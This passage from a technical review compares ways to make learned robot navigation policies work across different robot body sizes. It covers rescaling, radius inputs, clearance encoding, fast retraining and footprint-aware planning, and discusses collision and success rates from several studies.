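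The comparison also favored the rescaled single-size policy, which had trained in rooms that shrank from 8 to 5 m across as it improved. It also received the reciprocal of each laser distance, which makes small differences near the robot easier to detect. The rival had neither advantage. Together, these additions raised the single-size policy's best success rate in the most crowded training room from 62% to 81%. That room was 25 robot radii across, while the rival's 12 m training room was 24 to 60 radii across, depending on the robot. The rival therefore had less practice with tight gates.

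The test is decent evidence for rescaling among fixed obstacles, though it had one run per size. It is weak evidence against giving a policy its size as an input. GA3C-CADRL also takes radii as inputs, and it rarely failed at 0.5 m, well inside its training range.

The physical tests used a robot with a radius of 18 cm and two enlarged versions with radii of about 34 and 49 cm. The researchers entered radii 2 to 3 cm larger than the real ones to allow for errors in following the commanded path. All the robots completed their courses, including a course in which a person suddenly blocked the medium robot's way with obstacles. The largest robot drove only in a corridor because there wasn't enough space elsewhere.

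### One policy for many sizes

A policy that receives its robot's size as an input needs training on many sizes, just as a policy for crowds benefits from training at many densities. Recording drives with many different robots would be expensive, so *ExAug* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reuses recordings from existing robots and calculates what a robot of another size should have done in the same place.

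Their policy takes a camera image, an image of the goal, the robot's radius and its turning limit, and it returns a short series of commands. During training, a program estimates the depth of every pixel, converts the image into a cloud of points in space, and draws a radius at random between 0 and 1 m. It then follows the path that the commands would produce and penalises every point that ends up inside the robot's body:

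$$J_{\text{geo}} \ \propto\ \sum_{k}\sum_{i} g_{k,i}\,\left(r - d_{k,i}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the robot's radius and $d_{k,i}$ is the horizontal distance from its centre at step $k$ to point $i$. The weight $g_{k,i}$ is zero for points outside the body. One recorded corridor can thus supply training examples for robots of any radius in the range.

The penalty for contact increases with the depth of the overlap instead of being fixed, so the network learns how much more room a larger body needs.

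The evidence that the policy adapts to size consists of a few illustrated runs. With the radius set to 0.2 m, the robot took a narrow path past an obstacle, and with the radius set to 1 m, it took a wider route and still arrived. Hirose and colleagues also built a cardboard body that doubled the robot's size, but didn't report failure rates by size. On recorded drives, 94.5% of predicted paths avoided collision with the geometric penalty, compared with 91.9% without it. This supports the penalty in general but doesn't show how well it works for large bodies.

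Someone has to enter the radius by hand, so they can add a margin. Hirose and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 m for the part of the network that steers and 0.2 m for the part that predicts collisions and triggers an emergency stop. The robot then keeps its distance while driving but doesn't stop every time it passes through a narrow gap.

Later policies accept more detailed descriptions of the body. *CeRLP* (2026) describes a planner that attaches three body measurements to every point its sensors detect: how far the body extends forward, how far it extends backward, and its width. Training covers a continuous range of bodies and gradually adds more varied ones. The planner builds on DRL-DCLP, a 2025 policy for rectangular robots of different sizes and speed limits.

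Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, vary the body but don't tell the policy its dimensions. They trained a camera-based policy called RING on a million random robots, between 0.2 and 0.5 m wide, which had to find objects in simulated houses. Collisions didn't end an episode, but they cost time, and every step reduced the reward slightly. In one version, the researchers added a penalty of 0.1 for collisions. In another, they gave the policy 19 numbers describing its body and cameras. They tested each version on 2,000 random robots in 2,000 houses:

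| Version | Found the object | Collision rate | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size hidden, no penalty | 67.6% | 7.77% | 46.9% |
| Size hidden, collision penalty | 66.3% | 4.03% | 60.6% |
| Body described, no penalty | 69.4% | 8.0% | 46.5% |

(The collision rate is presumably per step, since more than half of the episodes in the first row had at least one collision.)

The penalty nearly halved RING's collision rate, and the small drop in success could be due to chance. Unlike the robot arm in Hao's experiment, RING didn't clearly fail to arrive more often as its collisions fell. It became more cautious with bodies of every size.

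RING, in the last row, seems to contradict the argument that a policy has to know its size. One reason may be that its robots varied little in width. The distance from the centre to the side ranged from 0.1 to 0.25 m, so the policy could be wrong by at most 15 cm, compared with 28 to 38 cm for Everett and colleagues' large robots. RING can also work out part of its size from its camera images and earlier steps. In one run, a tall robot with a low camera tried to drive under a bed, hit it, and then went around. Among people, the first bump is already a failure, and a policy that receives only its last three laser scans would soon lose any trace of it.

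Eftekhar and colleagues offer two other explanations. Many collisions may involve objects that the cameras never show, and knowing the body's size wouldn't help avoid those. There may also be a better way to feed the dimensions into the network. Their result shows that adding size as an input doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, but we can't tell from it how a policy that isn't given the body's size would handle a body 1 m wide.

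### Measuring from the edge of the body

A program can also calculate the free space before the network receives it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *DCLP++*, replace each laser distance with the clearance, the shortest distance from the detected point to the robot's footprint. For a rectangular robot that extends $a$ to the front and rear of its centre and $b$ to each side, a point at $(x, y)$ has the clearance

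$$\delta = \sqrt{\max(|x|-a,\,0)^2 + \max(|y|-b,\,0)^2}$$

The robot is 0.6 m long and 0.5 m wide, with the laser scanner at its centre. An obstacle 0.5 m from the scanner is 20 cm from the robot's body if it is directly in front, 25 cm if it is directly to the side, but only 11 cm if it is off a corner.

Wang and Zhang trained one version of a policy on laser distances and another on clearances, then tested both on the same 100 tasks. In each task, one robot had to cross a 20 m square among 20 moving obstacles, 12 of which avoided it and the rest of which ignored it. The version with laser distances succeeded in 42% of tasks and the version with clearances in 70%, averaged over two training runs. The researchers picked those two runs because training collapsed in others, so the averages reflect successful training rather than a typical attempt.

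The robot had the same body throughout training and testing, so in principle the network could have learned to convert distances into clearances. Providing clearance therefore seems to have made learning easier without adding information. Part of the gain comes from the encoding. The program encodes a clearance $\delta$ as roughly $1/\delta$, which grows very large just before contact, whereas the reciprocal of a laser distance never exceeds 4 at the edge of this robot. When Wang and Zhang switched to a formula that gives about 2.1 at contact, success fell to 39%, even though the input was still clearance.

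Wang and Zhang say that their experiment doesn't test transfer to other bodies. They add that transfer would also require suitable training coverage and control limits. A simple case with discs shows why. Suppose a policy trained at a radius of 0.12 m receives clearances, and a program now calculates them for a robot of radius 0.5 m. An obstacle appears 15 degrees to the left of the direction of travel, with 1 m of clearance. If the robot drives straight on, its centre passes the obstacle at a distance of

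$$(1 + r)\,\sin 15^\circ$$

This is 0.29 m for the small robot, which clears the obstacle by 0.17 m. For the large robot it is 0.39 m, less than its radius, so it hits the obstacle. Yet the network receives the same clearance and direction for both. The clearance shrinks as the large robot approaches, so the policy may still swerve, but later than it should.

Rescaling handles this case correctly because it preserves the ratio of every distance to the radius. The advantages of clearance are that it doesn't enlarge the learned margins and that it works for bodies that aren't round. For a rectangular body, Zhang, Zhang and Liu suggest rescaling with the circle that encloses it, but a long, narrow robot would then avoid gaps it could fit through.

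### A new policy or plan for each body

Transferring a policy is useful partly because training a new one can be slow. Zhang, Zhang and Liu report a training time of nearly a day, but *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training now takes less than a minute. Its simulator runs many copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor, and a short specification sets the robot's footprint, sensors, drive type and speed limits. With the fastest of three learning methods, five different robots took an average of 17 to 33 seconds to reach 100% success over their last 100 training episodes. The policies used on physical robots had trained for 30 to 50 seconds on average.

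On an unfamiliar map, the policies for the four physical robot types succeeded in about 91% of tasks. Each type then completed all five of its runs in a static indoor scene. Even with 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

A benchmark of 100 cluttered environments allows a rough comparison between a policy trained for one robot body and DRL-DCLP, which accepts many bodies. Both drove the same simulated robot. In the versions marked "with route", a separate planner supplied a path to follow.

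| Method | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL-DCLP | 71.5% | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| FlashNav | 80.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| DRL-DCLP with route | 88.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| FlashNav with route | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

FlashNav did better than DRL-DCLP because it timed out less often. The two collided about equally often, so training for one body didn't make the robot clearly safer. The methods also learn differently, and FlashNav limits the robot's speed near obstacles, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training for one body.

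Fast retraining fixes the mismatch in size but not the problem of other agents. Wang and colleagues trained each robot alone on a fixed map and left training with several robots to future work, although the physical robots did avoid people who stepped in their way. A policy shared by a team would need to be trained with many robots in the scene, and these results do not show that this would also take less than a minute.

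A planner that takes the robot's footprint as a parameter needs no training. *EXACT-MPPI* (Peng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the body as a polygon, which may have notches and projections. At each step, the program generates 1,000 random variations of its current plan, each covering the next 5 seconds. It calculates how close each variation would bring the body to 100 detected obstacle points, then averages the variations, giving much more weight to the good ones. Before the robot moves, the program checks the averaged plan. If any part of it would bring the body closer to an obstacle than a set margin, the robot stops and the program starts planning from scratch.

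To switch to another body, the user enters a new polygon and a description of how the robot moves, and the software is ready in under a second. A competing planner, NeuPAN, uses a neural network to estimate distances and needs about an hour of training for each footprint. For disc-shaped robots, ORCA is as easy to adapt as this software.

A robot's exact shape matters most when there is hardly any room. Peng and colleagues drove a T-shaped robot through corridors of different widths. When the robot's width was 60 to 90% of the narrowest opening, planners that filled in the notches of the T also reached the goal, sometimes faster than the planner that used the exact shape. When the robot was as wide as the opening, only the exact-shape planner got through. A disc-shaped robot doesn't get this advantage because it has no notches.

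Moving agents are a weakness for the planner because it assumes every obstacle will stay still for the next 5 seconds. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 5 m in that time. The planner replans with new scans as the robot moves, and Peng and colleagues limit their claims about moving obstacles to low speeds. The robot also stops when no plan passes the check, so it can freeze in a crowd.

### What each repair needs, and where it has been tried

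| Repair | What someone must supply for a new body | What to expect beyond the tested sizes | Other moving agents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and Liu | Radius and speed limits | Similar paths until scanner range or speed runs out | None, though a person added obstacles during one run |
| Radius as an input, Hirose and colleagues | Radius, turning limit and camera details | Unknown above 1 m, the largest radius in training | No other robots running the policy |
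| Varied bodies, size hidden, Eftekhar and colleagues | No dimensions | More collisions, since its caution suits bodies up to 0.5 m wide | None in the collision tests |
| Clearance, Wang and Zhang | Footprint and scanner position | Unknown, with only one body tested | 20 moving obstacles, 12 of which avoid the robot |
| Retraining, Wang and colleagues | Footprint, sensors and limits, plus about a minute of training | A policy suited to the new size, which needs its own tests | People stepping into the robot's path |
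| Planning with the footprint, Peng and colleagues | Footprint, motion model and a rough route | Correct geometry, but more stops where space is tight | Slow-moving obstacles |

(The third column is partly inference from how each method works.)

Rescaling is the obvious first choice for an existing laser-based policy if the robot is roughly round and has a long-range scanner. If the body changes only occasionally, retraining is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the old policy working at a new scale. For a forklift that picks up a different load every few minutes, a planner or policy that takes the footprint as an input works better.

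None of the tests in the table involved a team in which every robot used the repair, which is the situation where Everett and colleagues measured the 69% collision rate. In theory, rescaling carries over to such a team if all the robots have the same size and can reach the required speeds, because the neighbours' radii and speeds grow by the same factor. It doesn't carry over to a team of mixed sizes. When a robot of radius 0.5 m meets one of radius 0.12 m, the larger robot's network receives a neighbour of radius 3 cm that moves at a quarter of its real speed. The policy learned to share collision avoidance with robots like itself, and it may not do so sensibly with such a neighbour.

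Everett and colleagues' 100 four-robot cases would be a good test of whether the robots collide mainly because the laser-based policy doesn't account for their own size. The policy could run through the cases three times: unchanged, with the difference in radius subtracted from every laser distance, and fully rescaled. If this explanation is right, subtraction alone should prevent many of the 69 collisions, and rescaling should prevent more, if the simulator lets the robots drive fast enough. If most of the collisions remain, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.
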